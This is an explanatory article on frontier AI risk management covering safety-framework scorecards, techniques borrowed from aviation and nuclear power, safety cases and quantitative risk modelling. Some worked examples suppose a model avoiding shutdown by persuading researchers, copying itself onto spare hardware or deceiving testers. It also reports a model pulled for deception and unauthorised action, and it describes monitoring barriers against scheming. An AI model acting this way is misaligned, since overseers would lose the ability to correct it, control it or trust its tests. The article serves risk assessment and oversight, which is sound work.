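| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Naver, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting release | 9 | Magic, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Set timing for tests | 9 | Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |
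| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |
| Full elicitation in tests | 7 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |

Only seven companies commit to drawing out a model's full abilities when they test it. The other elements depend on this commitment, because a developer that underestimates its model may not notice that it has crossed a threshold, and so may not apply the safeguards that threshold requires.

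The count makes the companies look more alike than they are, because it marks a promise as present whether it is vague or firm. METR credits xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, with conditions for halting release, but Stelling and colleagues quote xAI as saying it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks are "material and unjustifiable". All 12 frameworks provide for accountability in some form, but seven don't mention internal audit.

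### How Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, scored the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria to measure differences that a simple count does not show. The criteria cover risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment (the safeguards) and governance, and each area counts for a quarter of the overall score. A framework could receive 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on each criterion, and firm wording such as "we will" scored higher than tentative wording such as "we may consider". One researcher scored the first three areas, another scored governance, and two more reviewed all the results for consistency.

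| Company | Identification | Analysis and evaluation | Treatment | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
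| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Best of every peer | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

For the bottom row, Stelling and colleagues combined the highest scores that any company achieved on each criterion. A company that copied all its competitors' best provisions would score 54%, three times the median, which suggests that companies could improve a good deal without inventing anything. The combined score is 75% in governance, where companies can copy practices from other industries, but only 39% in analysis and evaluation, because no company has good answers to some of the questions.

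One of the weakest areas comes at the start of the process. No company scored above 10% for committing to look for kinds of risk that aren't already on its list. Amazon and G42, an Abu Dhabi company, say adversarial testing may reveal new risks, and NVIDIA says it may test for emerging ones, but none describes a process designed to find them. This is a serious gap because the technology's abilities can surprise its makers, and a company that tests only for biological weapons and cyberattacks will not find other dangers before its users do.

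The other is risk tolerance. Nine of the 12 companies scored below 10% for defining it, and the best, Meta, scored 22%. Some do say what kind of harm they consider intolerable, which for xAI is more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. But no company says how probable such a harm would have to be before it acted. The benefits agency's limit was a number of refusals a year, which it could compare with its test results. xAI's figure covers only severity, so its framework would read the same whether the company accepted a one in ten chance of 100 deaths or a one in a million chance.

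No company specifies a measurable target for its filters, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to bypass them. Measures against loss of control, where an AI system escapes human direction, are mostly research plans, and the median score for them was 6%. None of the 12 companies promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

Some commitments have weakened. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, which the company removed from the final version in August 2025. xAI's Grok 4 model, released the month before, had already exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattack skills.

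The scores measure whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process is any good or whether the company follows it. A company could define its thresholds clearly, set them too high to catch anything dangerous and still score well.

The criteria also come from the group that produced the scorecard. They adapt a 2025 proposal, led by scorecard co-author Siméon Campos, to apply the practices of industries such as nuclear power and aviation to AI. Stelling and colleagues describe the criteria as an aspiration and say that low scores are natural in such a young field. Anthropic's 34% therefore means that its policy went about a third of the way towards SaferAI's ideal. Someone who doubted that nuclear power was the right model would choose different criteria and might get a different ranking.

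SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, which it then ranked third, ahead of those from Meta, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Stelling and colleagues disclose this in footnotes. A framework written with help from the people who set the criteria is likely to address those criteria, and G42 did best in governance, scoring 90% for both its risk committee and its external audits. The scoring may still have been fair, and Stelling and colleagues published their reasons for every score so that others can check. But G42's rank is weak evidence that its framework is better than Google DeepMind's.

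The scores are also becoming outdated. Stelling and colleagues assessed Anthropic's policy of May 2025, which the company has since replaced. That policy received the survey's highest score and contained some of the provisions behind the 54%.

### What a panel of experts made of the companies

The Future of Life Institute covers more of what companies do and relies more openly on expert opinion. Its Summer 2026 index grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Staff collected public documents and news reports and sent the companies a survey, which five answered. Seven experts in AI and its governance, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then gave each company a grade from A to F in the areas they knew best. The institute set no weights for the indicators within an area. It averaged the experts' grades for each area, then averaged the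 six area grades.

The six indicators in the "risk assessment" area cover tests that companies have carried out, not their stated commitments. They include tests for dangerous abilities, the quality of elicitation, uplift trials and outside testing before release. A separate area grades the published frameworks. The overall score in this table runs from 0 to 4.3.

| Company | Risk assessment, Future of Life Institute | Safety framework, Future of Life Institute | Overall, Future of Life Institute | Overall, Stelling and colleagues |
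|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | 2.66 | 34% |
| OpenAI | C+ | C+ | 2.28 | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | 2.01 | 20% |
| Meta | D+ | C- | 1.32 | 21% |
| Z.ai | F | D- | 0.88 | Not scored |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | D- | 0.87 | Not scored |
| xAI | D- | D | 0.65 | 16% |
| DeepSeek | F | F | 0.47 | Not scored |
| Mistral | F | F | 0.33 | Not scored |

The three leaders earned their C+ for risk assessment by documenting their tests, running them on versions of the model that don't refuse dangerous requests, and bringing in some outside testers. The experts marked them down because no company had run an uplift trial on the flagship model that the index considered, and almost none had obtained a truly independent review of its tests. OpenAI disclosed that its staff had used the model widely before outside testing finished. One expert also objected that the companies define dangerous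 abilities too narrowly and don't explain how they choose which risks to test for.

These grades are harder to check than the percentages from Stelling and colleagues, because the institute keeps each expert's grades confidential and lets the experts decide what matters most. Some indicators also reward companies for agreeing or cooperating with campaigners. One credits companies that endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe, and another credits those that answered the institute's survey. Both are in the information-sharing area, so they affect the overall score but not the risk assessment grade.

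The institute's own experts graded the published frameworks, but they used SaferAI's four categories and evidence that SaferAI supplied. Both scorecards put Anthropic and OpenAI at the top for their frameworks, so these results are not fully independent.

### Why Meta and Google DeepMind change places

Stelling and colleagues scored Meta at 21% and Google DeepMind at 20%. The institute put Google DeepMind well ahead, at 2.01 to Meta's 1.32. AI Lab Watch, another scorecard, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

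Most of the disagreement comes from differences in what the scorecards count. Stelling and colleagues looked only at the published frameworks, and Meta's was unusually explicit. It described the catastrophic outcomes the company wanted to prevent, with scenarios for how each might happen, and gave more detail about monitoring models after release. Google DeepMind lost points for relying more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". The other scorecards also consider work such as safety research and the documentation published with each model. Google DeepMind has done more of this, so Meta's overall record can be weaker even though its policy is more explicit.

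That doesn't explain everything, because the institute's experts also preferred Google DeepMind's framework when using SaferAI's categories, giving it a C and Meta's a C-. They praised Meta's scenarios but criticised its inadequate treatment of chemical and biological risks and its failure to disclose its thresholds. They also read later versions of the frameworks, which both companies had updated by the time of the index, and could weight each category as they liked.

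Stelling and colleagues' own scores for the two companies are also very close. The four area scores average 21.25% for Meta and 20.5% for Google DeepMind, a gap of 0.75 points. If all 65 criteria counted equally, raising one criterion from 25% to 50% would add about 0.4 points to a company's total, so two or three such changes, on criteria where Stelling and colleagues say reasonable evaluators might disagree, would put Google DeepMind ahead.

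## Approach three: borrow the techniques of hazardous industries

Stelling and colleagues adapted their scoring criteria from *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), by Siméon Campos and colleagues. That framework draws on aviation and nuclear power. Engineers in those industries, and in chemicals, have worked for decades to prevent rare and very damaging accidents.

### Why copy older industries

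Techniques from these industries cover the whole path from cause to harm, which a capability test leaves out, and the safeguards along it, including those that depend on people. Koessler and Schuett point out that people in aviation realised only over recent decades that risk assessment has to cover human and organisational factors as well as technical ones. An AI developer that examines only its model risks overlooking those factors too.

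Borrowing these techniques also takes fairly little effort. Some of the diagrams are quick to draw, and Campos and colleagues recommend starting the work before the final training run, when it burdens the developer least. Even so, Ziosi and colleagues find that people have done comparatively little to apply established risk methods to frontier AI.

Koessler and Schuett, who wrote the most thorough review of techniques worth borrowing, expect risk managers in other industries to find their suggestions obvious and call this "a feature, not a bug". They don't think the techniques are enough on their own, and want companies to test their models for dangerous abilities too.

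### How Koessler and Schuett chose ten techniques

They began with IEC 31010, an international standard that catalogues risk assessment techniques, and added others from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories, for a total of more than 100. They then removed techniques that consider only an organisation's own losses, neglect rare disasters, help people perform routine tasks reliably, or were meant for judging whether hardware will break. Among the rest, they favoured techniques that handle complicated interactions and uncertainty about the future, and that bring together people with different knowledge. They mostly preferred verbal methods to numerical ones because they doubted that anyone could reliably estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe.

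One of the exclusions may already be out of date. In 2023 Koessler and Schuett saw no routine task at an AGI company in which a slip could cause a catastrophe, but they advised companies to reconsider if employees began overseeing dangerous AI systems. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company now monitors its frontier models in most settings, including all internal use with tools. Anyone who has to respond to the alerts has a routine task that matters a great deal.

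The ten techniques that remained cover the three steps of an assessment:

| Step | Technique | What a team does | Main limitation | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identify | Scenario analysis | Writes several plausible futures and looks for risks in each | Little evidence that the scenarios come true | Recommended |
| Identify | Fishbone diagram | Works backwards from an event to its causes | Ignores feedback between causes | Recommended |
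| Identify | Typologies and taxonomies | Sorts known risks into categories to expose gaps | Slow to build and rarely complete | Strongly recommended |
| Analyse | Causal mapping | Draws arrows between events to find loops and clusters | Gives no likelihoods | Recommended |
| Analyse | Delphi method | Collects anonymous expert estimates over several rounds | Weak on unprecedented events | Strongly recommended |
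| Analyse | Cross-impact analysis | Asks experts how each event changes the odds of the others | Can take months and may neglect extremes | Encouraged |
| Analyse | Bow tie | Maps the safeguards before and after an event | Ignores interactions between safeguards | Recommended |
| Analyse | STPA | Looks for ways that control can fail even if no part breaks | Hard to learn and slow to apply | Encouraged |
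| Evaluate | Checklists | Answers set questions before routine decisions | Misses risks that nobody has thought of | Encouraged |
| Evaluate | Risk matrices | Ranks risks on a grid of consequence and likelihood | Invites invalid comparisons | Strongly recommended |

The advice depends on how much effort a technique takes as well as how well it suits AI. STPA and cross-impact analysis deal best with complicated interactions, which Koessler and Schuett made a priority, but both get the weakest endorsement because they are so laborious.

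Sorting risks into categories can reveal ones that nobody had listed. Google DeepMind researchers arranged published accounts of AI catastrophe in a grid, by technical cause and by path to disaster, and found combinations that nobody had written about. But the work can be slow. Another Google DeepMind taxonomy, which covers risks from language models, has 23 authors. Koessler and Schuett recommend maintaining at least two such schemes for catastrophic risks, because any single one will have gaps.

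Their scheme classifies impact assessments like Canada's as checklists. They also offer a variant of the risk matrix for cases in which nobody can estimate likelihood. The team instead rates how vulnerable the system is, based on the strength of its safeguards.

### Tracing a refusal back to its causes

To draw a fishbone diagram, a team writes an unwanted event at the fish's head. The main bones are categories of cause, such as equipment, people, methods, management, money and surroundings. In each category the team asks "why?" or "how might that occur?" until the answers stop being useful. Koessler and Schuett's example is a failed aircraft tyre. One cause is mismatched tyres, which may be there because someone replaced an old tyre with a newer version.

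The benefits agency would write "we refuse a valid claim" at the head of the fishbone diagram. Under equipment, it would write that the model misreads the date on a payslip. Asking why, repeatedly, would show that the image is blurred because the claimant photographed the payslip on an old phone, and that they did so because the local office with the scanner has closed. A test of the model would find the misread dates but not the closed office, and putting a scanner in a library may be cheaper than improving the model.

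An AI company could put "the model avoids shutdown during a test" at the head of a fishbone diagram. Koessler and Schuett suggest including the researchers among the causes. The team would ask whether the model could persuade a researcher not to switch it off, and whether there is a time, such as a change of shift, when nobody is watching.

The diagram can't represent loops, such as rival companies each cutting corners because the others do. If the team leaves out a category, it misses the causes that belong there. The exercise may also only organize what the participants already knew, especially on subjects they have thought about for years.

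### Asking experts separately

The Delphi method, which began in military forecasting, combines experts' judgements without letting the most senior or the loudest person dominate. Organisers send the experts a question, and each replies separately with an estimate and reasons. The organisers share the answers and reasons anonymously, and the experts may revise their estimates. The process usually takes two to four rounds and ends when the experts agree or stop changing their minds.

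Suppose the agency wants to know how many of its 200 wrongly refused claimants will lose their homes. Four experts answer 3, 5, 10 and 60. The person who said 60, a debt adviser, explains that many claimants are already a month behind with the rent, so even a two-week delay can start an eviction. The others hadn't known this, and in the next round the answers are 15, 20, 25 and 50. The change is useful because the experts learned a relevant fact. Moving towards the average would also have brought their answers closer together, but without adding any information.

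Koessler and Schuett suggest that a company use the method before a release to estimate, for example, how likely rivals are to rush out their own models in response. OpenAI had already consulted professional forecasters before launching GPT-4, and they predicted that a delay would reduce competitive pressure.

The evidence for the method is reasonably good where people can check the answers. It usually does better than an average of individual judgements or an ordinary group discussion on known quantities and near-term forecasts. Koessler and Schuett found only one study of its long-term accuracy, a 30-year forecast about the mental health profession in the United States, in which participants judged correctly whether 14 of 18 scenarios would happen. This is encouraging, but it is only weak evidence of how well the method would forecast an AI catastrophe, for which there are no past cases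 to learn from. Outside experts may also need confidential information that a company won't share, and a full exercise can take months.

### A bow tie for a wrongly refused claimant

A bow tie diagram puts the unwanted event in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. The team draws barriers meant to prevent the event between it and each cause, and barriers meant to limit the damage between it and each consequence. Koessler and Schuett illustrate the diagram with a study from the chemical industry, in which a factory makes a faulty product because someone used the wrong materials. Labels on the materials are a barrier on the left, and a final inspection before the product leaves the warehouse is one on the right.

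The agency's bow tie might read like this, from left to right:

- Causes: the model misreads a blurred payslip, misunderstands a claimant who writes poorly in the official language, or applies benefit rules that have since changed.
- Barriers before the event: software rejects blurred images and asks for new ones, staff retest the model on old claims after every rule change, and a caseworker reads each refusal before it goes out.
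- Event: the agency refuses a valid claim.
- Barriers after the event: the letter gives the reason and explains how to appeal, the agency makes an emergency payment while it considers the appeal, and an auditor rechecks a sample of refusals each month.
- Consequences: the claimant misses the rent, borrows at a high rate, loses a home, or gives up on money that the law provides.

Drawing it up reveals a weakness on the right-hand side. The appeal depends on the claimant understanding a letter, but people who write poorly in the official language are both more likely to be wrongly refused and less likely to appeal. The agency could fix this by phoning claimants.

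More detailed versions include the conditions that weaken a barrier. For instance, caseworkers with a long queue may be tempted to approve refusals without reading them, so a manager could add some known errors to the queue to see whether the caseworkers catch them.

For an AI company, Koessler and Schuett put "the model copies itself" in the middle of the diagram. On the left, the model might gain access to spare hardware or talk someone into providing it. The barriers there include cutting the hardware off from networks and requiring several people to approve access. On the right, the barriers include software that looks for copies. Koessler and Schuett note that a company would have to protect some of these diagrams, since an attacker could use them to find the company's weak points.

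The bow tie's main flaw is that it treats the barriers as independent. Suppose caseworkers catch three in four of the model's 800 wrongful refusals, and appeals correct half of the remaining 200 before the rent is due. That leaves 100 people without their money. But the same caseworkers may read the refusals and decide the appeals, so a backlog could weaken both barriers. If it cuts both success rates to one in four, caseworkers miss 600 wrongful refusals and appeals correct only 150 of them, leaving 450 people without their money. An estimate that counted only the first barrier's failure would be 300.

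### Accidents in which nothing breaks

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) deals with interactions of this kind. It assumes that an accident can happen even when every part works as intended, which is common in systems with a lot of software. The analyst defines the system and lists the losses to prevent, the hazardous states that could lead to them, and the constraints that should keep the system out of those states. The analyst then draws the system as a set of controllers, human or automatic, each of which acts on a process and gets feedback from it.

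The next step is the most laborious. For every action a controller can take, the analyst asks when it would be unsafe to omit it, to take it in the wrong circumstances, to take it too early or too late, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long. The analyst then looks for reasons why a controller might do any of these. Koessler and Schuett describe an analysis of an aircraft's wheel brakes. In one unsafe case, the crew don't brake by hand when the automatic brakes are doing too little. One possible cause is that a wheel-speed signal drops briefly to zero while the anti-skid system operates, misleading the controllers about the aircraft's motion.

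At the benefits agency, a manager decides how strictly the model should judge claims. The manager sees the queue length and the number of complaints, but appeal results go to the legal department. After a strict setting shortens the queue, the manager makes the model stricter still, although appeals are succeeding at twice the old rate. The software hasn't failed and nobody has broken a rule. The agency can fix this by sending the appeal results to the manager every month.

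For an AI company preparing to train a model, the loss might be the model escaping human control. The controllers are engineers, managers and automatic shutdown systems, and their feedback includes tests during training. If the model deceives the testers, the controllers will act on false information even though all the equipment works. Koessler and Schuett think STPA is better suited to keeping a model under control than to giving it the right aims.

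STPA's inventors claim that it finds more causes of accidents than other techniques. Koessler and Schuett cite a textbook whose authors think it may find different causes instead. There is also no standard way to apply it. Koessler and Schuett recommend starting with a bow tie and using STPA for the complicated parts. This would suit the agency, because the bow tie would show that both barriers depend on the same caseworkers.

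### Safety cases

A safety case is meant to show that the safeguards are good enough, which none of these diagrams does. It consists of a claim that a system is safe enough for a stated use, evidence for that claim, and an argument that connects the two.

The agency's redesigned system, in which the model can only approve a claim or pass it to a caseworker, is a simple example. The safety claim is that the model won't wrongly refuse anyone. The argument is that it cannot refuse claims, and the evidence is the program's code and a year of decision records. Safety engineers call a reason to doubt such an argument a defeater. In this case, caseworkers might come to assume that the model passes on only dubious claims, and refuse more of them. The safety claim would still be true, but people with valid claims would lose money. The agency should have made a claim about the whole system, including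 staff, such as "we wrongly refuse no more than 100 people a year".

Developers make an inability argument when they argue that a model can't do something dangerous. They can instead concede that a model has a dangerous ability but argue that filters, monitoring and limits on access will stop people from exploiting it. They can also argue that the model is very unlikely to attempt harm, whatever its abilities, or that releasing it adds little risk because rival models with weaker safeguards can already do the same. Inability arguments are the simplest, but they will no longer hold as a developer's models improve.

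Google DeepMind has published a safety case of this kind for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It concerns scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developer didn't intend. Google DeepMind argued that to cause severe harm this way, a model needs both the stealth of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, meaning knowledge of its own circumstances. It then argued from tests on stand-in tasks that Gemini lacked at least one of these. If a model does need both, lacking either makes it safe in this respect.

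### What Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI do now

Google has gone furthest in making safety cases part of its rules. Google DeepMind (2025) announced that a model past a critical capability level (its term for a capability threshold) would go on general release only after a corporate body had approved a safety case. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), updated in April, a safety case supplements a wider assessment of residual risk. Google requires one before an external release and, if the threshold concerns automated AI research, before high-risk use by its own staff. It doesn't require one for further development. Google's "appropriate governance function" makes the decision, and Google may revise the case after release if it learns of incidents.

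The framework also lets Google consider what other companies' models can already do when it decides whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable. To measure whether the model has crossed a threshold for misuse, Google uses a strict baseline, a world without generative AI. A dangerous model could therefore cross the threshold and still go on sale because a competitor's is just as dangerous.

OpenAI took up safety cases later. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that matching the rigour of those in aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because each new level of ability brings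 new complexity. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the guidelines cover containment, monitoring and tests of the model's behaviour. They also call for pre-mortems, in which staff set out in advance how a run could go wrong, and for approval by the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist.

By 18 November, OpenAI was listing safety cases among the processes it had introduced. A model now has to pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before it is released to customers. OpenAI uses several layers of protection so that one can fail without disaster, and how much it relies on each layer varies by stage. During training, when it is less sure of a model's behaviour, it depends mainly on isolating and monitoring the model. It says a July incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face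 showed that isolation alone was not enough.

Seven weeks is a short time to reach a standard that OpenAI itself expected to be difficult, so these safety cases may be well short of aviation's. But the company did cancel the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra in September, after tests found that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and more inclined to act without permission. Koessler and Schuett consider it essential to link risk assessments to decisions in this way, and warn that doing so may cost more than the assessment itself.

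OpenAI has also asked outsiders to test the kind of claims a safety case would contain. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo Research will examine four such claims: that training didn't reward subversion, that strong tests don't provoke it, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it if they did. If the last claim fails, the evidence for the others becomes weaker, because subversion might have gone unnoticed.

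Anthropic's nearest equivalent to a safety case is its regular risk report, which METR has reviewed.

### An outside review of Google DeepMind's argument

The best evidence on how well an AI safety case holds up to scrutiny comes from *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026). Six reviewers each spent about a day a week for three months examining the case using Assurance 2.0, a method for building and checking safety arguments. They searched for defeaters (reasons the argument might fail), independently worked out how a model inside Google could cause severe harm, and compared the results with the company's argument.

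They found that Google DeepMind hadn't defined "severe harm", so they supplied their own definition, which includes losses above $1 billion. They couldn't tell whether "the model" included the tools and memory that Google might connect to it, or whether "internal deployment" meant a research team or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. They also couldn't tell whether anyone had used the safety case to decide whether to release Gemini.

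Barrett and colleagues also disputed Google DeepMind's central argument, that a model needs exceptional stealth to cause severe harm because people under normal supervision can't cause it. They cited two accidents. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, at an estimated cost of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after faulty software sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. Both accidents required only access to an important system and a failure of ordinary checks, not stealth.

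Knight Capital's loss is less than half the reviewers' $1 billion threshold, so only CrowdStrike meets their definition. One counter-example is still enough to refute a claim that something can't happen. It shows that Google DeepMind's argument didn't rule out Gemini being dangerous, not that Gemini was dangerous. The reviewers weren't wholly neutral about method. Robin Bloomfield, one of them, helped create Assurance 2.0, and some of their complaints are about departures from the notation it uses. They praised Google DeepMind for publishing its tests and for being more explicit about its reasoning than most developers.

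### Systems that keep changing

The main objection to this approach is that it suits systems with clear boundaries and known ways of failing. An aircraft has a list of parts and changes little from one flight to the next. A frontier model can gain unplanned abilities in training, and its customers connect it to tools its developer has never seen. Bow tie and fishbone diagrams contain only the causes that someone thought of. Koessler and Schuett accept part of this objection. They left out fault trees, a classic technique of the nuclear industry, partly because the technique may be too simple for AI.

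A safety case that omits a risk could make matters worse, because a neat, complete-looking argument gives readers confidence and they can't see what is missing. Mowshowitz says OpenAI's guidelines would be "miles ahead" of current practice, but worries about relying on lists of known risks. Even with every item in place, Mowshowitz wouldn't count the result as a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI.

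Some proponents reply that AI researchers have borrowed the form of the safety case without enough of the discipline behind it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), by researchers in safety assurance, finds significant limitations in the safety cases that the AI alignment community has proposed, and argues for rebuilding them using established safety engineering methods. One such method, STPA, answers part of the objection because it looks for dangerous interactions and doesn't need a list of parts that might break.

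*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) addresses unknown risks with a checklist of possible defeaters. Developers who argue that a model can't help with cyberattacks have to consider, for instance, whether attackers have tools that nobody knows about, whether assumptions in one safety case contradict those in another, whether anyone has looked for evidence against the claim, and whether they have acknowledged that some risks are unpredictable. In the sample answer, the developer admits the limits of its evidence and plans to monitor for unforeseen risks, but monitoring helps only if the developer detects a harm while it is still small enough to stop.

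The review of Gemini's safety case supports a more modest defence of the method. The reviewers could find that Google DeepMind's premise about supervised employees was wrong, or at least unproven, because the company had written it down instead of simply announcing that Gemini was safe. On this view, a safety case is most useful when others can criticise it, so a developer that keeps its case private loses much of the benefit.

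To deal with models that keep changing, Barrett and colleagues also recommend that a developer state and justify how long its safety case will remain valid, and explain what behaviour would show that it no longer holds. Google DeepMind's argument, for example, depends on Gemini lacking certain abilities, yet the company is working to give its models some of those abilities because they make better products. An aircraft maker can often keep the same safety case for an unmodified aircraft for years, but the developer of a frontier model might have to write a new one for every release.

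## Approach four: estimate the probability and size of harm

A safety case ends in a claim that a system is safe enough, and readers can check that claim more easily when "enough" is a number. The benefits agency could test its model on past benefits applications against its figure of 100 wrongful refusals a year. A developer worried about fraud or cyberattacks has no comparable records to test on, because much of the harm hasn't happened yet and other people will cause it in places the developer can't see.

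Some specialists try to estimate the harm anyway. They build a risk model, a description of the steps from a hazard to a harm, and give each step a probability and the harm a size. The result is a figure such as an expected loss in dollars a year. (A risk model is a calculation, and the AI model is one of the things that goes into it.)

### What a number lets people do

In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) argue for estimating risk numerically. They work at SaferAI, the nonprofit that scored the companies' frameworks. They argue that capability thresholds specify when a developer should add safeguards but don't measure how much risk the safeguards remove, so nobody can tell whether they are sufficient.

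Officials can also use numerical estimates to compare risks. If AI-assisted fraud and AI-assisted hacking are both rated "high", an official still doesn't know which to spend money on first, or whether either matters as much as ordinary burglary.

A limit also needs a number to be enforceable. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires that failures which would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely occur less than once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flying by a single aircraft. Because this limit includes a probability, a regulator can judge whether an aircraft maker has met it. xAI's figure of 100 deaths came without a probability, so it is much less useful to a regulator.

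A numerical prediction is also easier to prove wrong than a prediction of a "significant" increase. If a risk model predicts that losses will grow tenfold and they stay flat, its builders have to find the mistake. Numbers for each step can also show whether two experts disagree about how many criminals there are or about how often the criminals succeed.

Murray and colleagues think drawing up the steps is worthwhile even if nobody adds the numbers. It can show that an attack depends on one difficult stage, or that a developer has tested a model thoroughly for an ability that hardly matters.

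### Fault trees and event trees

The technique comes largely from nuclear power and aerospace. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, which Jackson and colleagues call the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure in a complex system.

A fault tree starts with the disaster and works backwards to its causes. Suppose a reactor's cooling fails if two pumps both fail, and each pump fails independently on 1 occasion in 100. The engineer multiplies the probabilities and gets 1 in 10,000. Now suppose a single valve can also stop the cooling, and it fails on 1 occasion in 1,000. Either cause is enough, so the engineer adds the two probabilities and gets about 11 in 10,000. Nearly all of that risk comes from the valve, so adding a third pump would barely reduce it.

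An event tree starts with a failure, such as a burst pipe, and branches at each safety system according to whether it works. For example, with invented figures, if a pipe bursts once in 100 years, the cooling then fails 11 times in 10,000, and the containment building fails in one in ten of those cases, radiation escapes about once in 900,000 years. The study's methods use this kind of arithmetic.

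Shared causes can make this calculation wrong, as they did in the agency's bow tie. If both pumps run off the same power supply, one blackout stops them both. Trees also need a list of parts that can fail, but Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* that modern AI systems don't divide neatly into parts.

### A fraud calculation

The same logic works for crime. In an invented example, 100 groups of fraudsters send companies false invoices. Each group makes 10 attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $200,000. That makes 1,000 attempts, 50 successful frauds and $10 million in losses a year.

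Then the groups start using an AI model. They write faster, so each group makes 15 attempts, and they write better, so 6% of attempts succeed. The loss rises to $18 million a year, an uplift of $8 million.

| Situation | Attempts a year | Success rate | Successful frauds | Yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1,000 | 5% | 50 | $10 million |
| AI | 1,500 | 6% | 90 | $18 million |
| AI, with a safeguard in the model | 1,500 | 5% | 75 | $15 million |
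| AI, with stricter checks by banks | 1,500 | 3% | 45 | $9 million |

Suppose the developer adds a safeguard that stops the model from polishing false invoices, and the success rate returns to 5%. The loss is still $15 million because the criminals are making 50% more attempts than they used to, so a developer that looked only at the success rate might wrongly think it had solved the problem. The safeguard saves $3 million a year, which the developer can compare with its cost.

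The last row comes from dividing the success rate into steps. To succeed, a fraudster has to reach an employee who can pay (a 50% chance), persuade that employee (20%) and move the money before the bank stops the transfer (50%), for an overall chance of 5%. AI improves only the persuasion, from 20% to 24%, which raises the total to 6%. If banks then learned to stop three-quarters of transfers instead of half, the success rate would drop to 3%. The yearly loss would be lower than before the criminals had AI, without any action by the AI developer. A test of the model's writing would not cover this effect of the banks' defences.

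### When the numbers are ranges

Nobody could know that each group will make exactly 15 attempts. Suppose the best anyone can say is that each will make either 10 or 20, with equal probability, and that either 4% or 8% of attempts will succeed, also with equal probability. The averages are still 15 and 6%.

If the two are independent, there are four equally likely results: losses of $8 million, $16 million, $16 million and $32 million. The average is still $18 million, but there is now a one in four chance of losing $32 million, which a regulator with a limit of $30 million could not see from the average alone.

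The two probably aren't independent, though. An AI model that can write very convincing invoices can probably also send out a lot of them. If the uncertainty in both comes entirely from how capable the AI is, they will be high together or low together, so the only possible results are $8 million and $32 million. The average rises to $20 million, and the chance of exceeding the limit doubles to one in two.

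Each added factor increases the error. Suppose the loss from each fraud is also uncertain, either $100,000 or $300,000. If all three factors are independent, the chance of the worst result, $48 million, is one in eight and the average is still $18 million. If the factors are always all high or all low, the chance is one in two and the average is $26 million. Only the assumption about how the factors are linked differs between the two cases.

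Real risk models have more factors and continuous ranges, so their builders use Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks a random value for each factor from its range, calculates the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times. The share of runs with losses above $30 million is the estimated chance of breaking the limit. Simulation alone doesn't solve the independence problem, because picking each value separately treats the factors as independent, however many runs there are.

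Rare, enormous losses are another difficulty. Suppose one successful fraud in 1,000 costs $100 million. With 90 successful frauds a year, that would happen about once in 11 years, so an expert thinking about a typical year could easily leave it out, even though it would add $9 million to the average yearly loss. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably underestimates total risk in cases like this, and they recommend modelling such events separately.

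### Murray and colleagues' six steps

Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) observe in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that building the scenarios and estimating the probabilities are often separate lines of research in AI. Murray and colleagues combine them in a six-step method.

| Step | What the team does | In the fraud example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Choose scenarios | Combines types of attacker, target and method, and keeps the most important combinations | Organised groups send companies false invoices |
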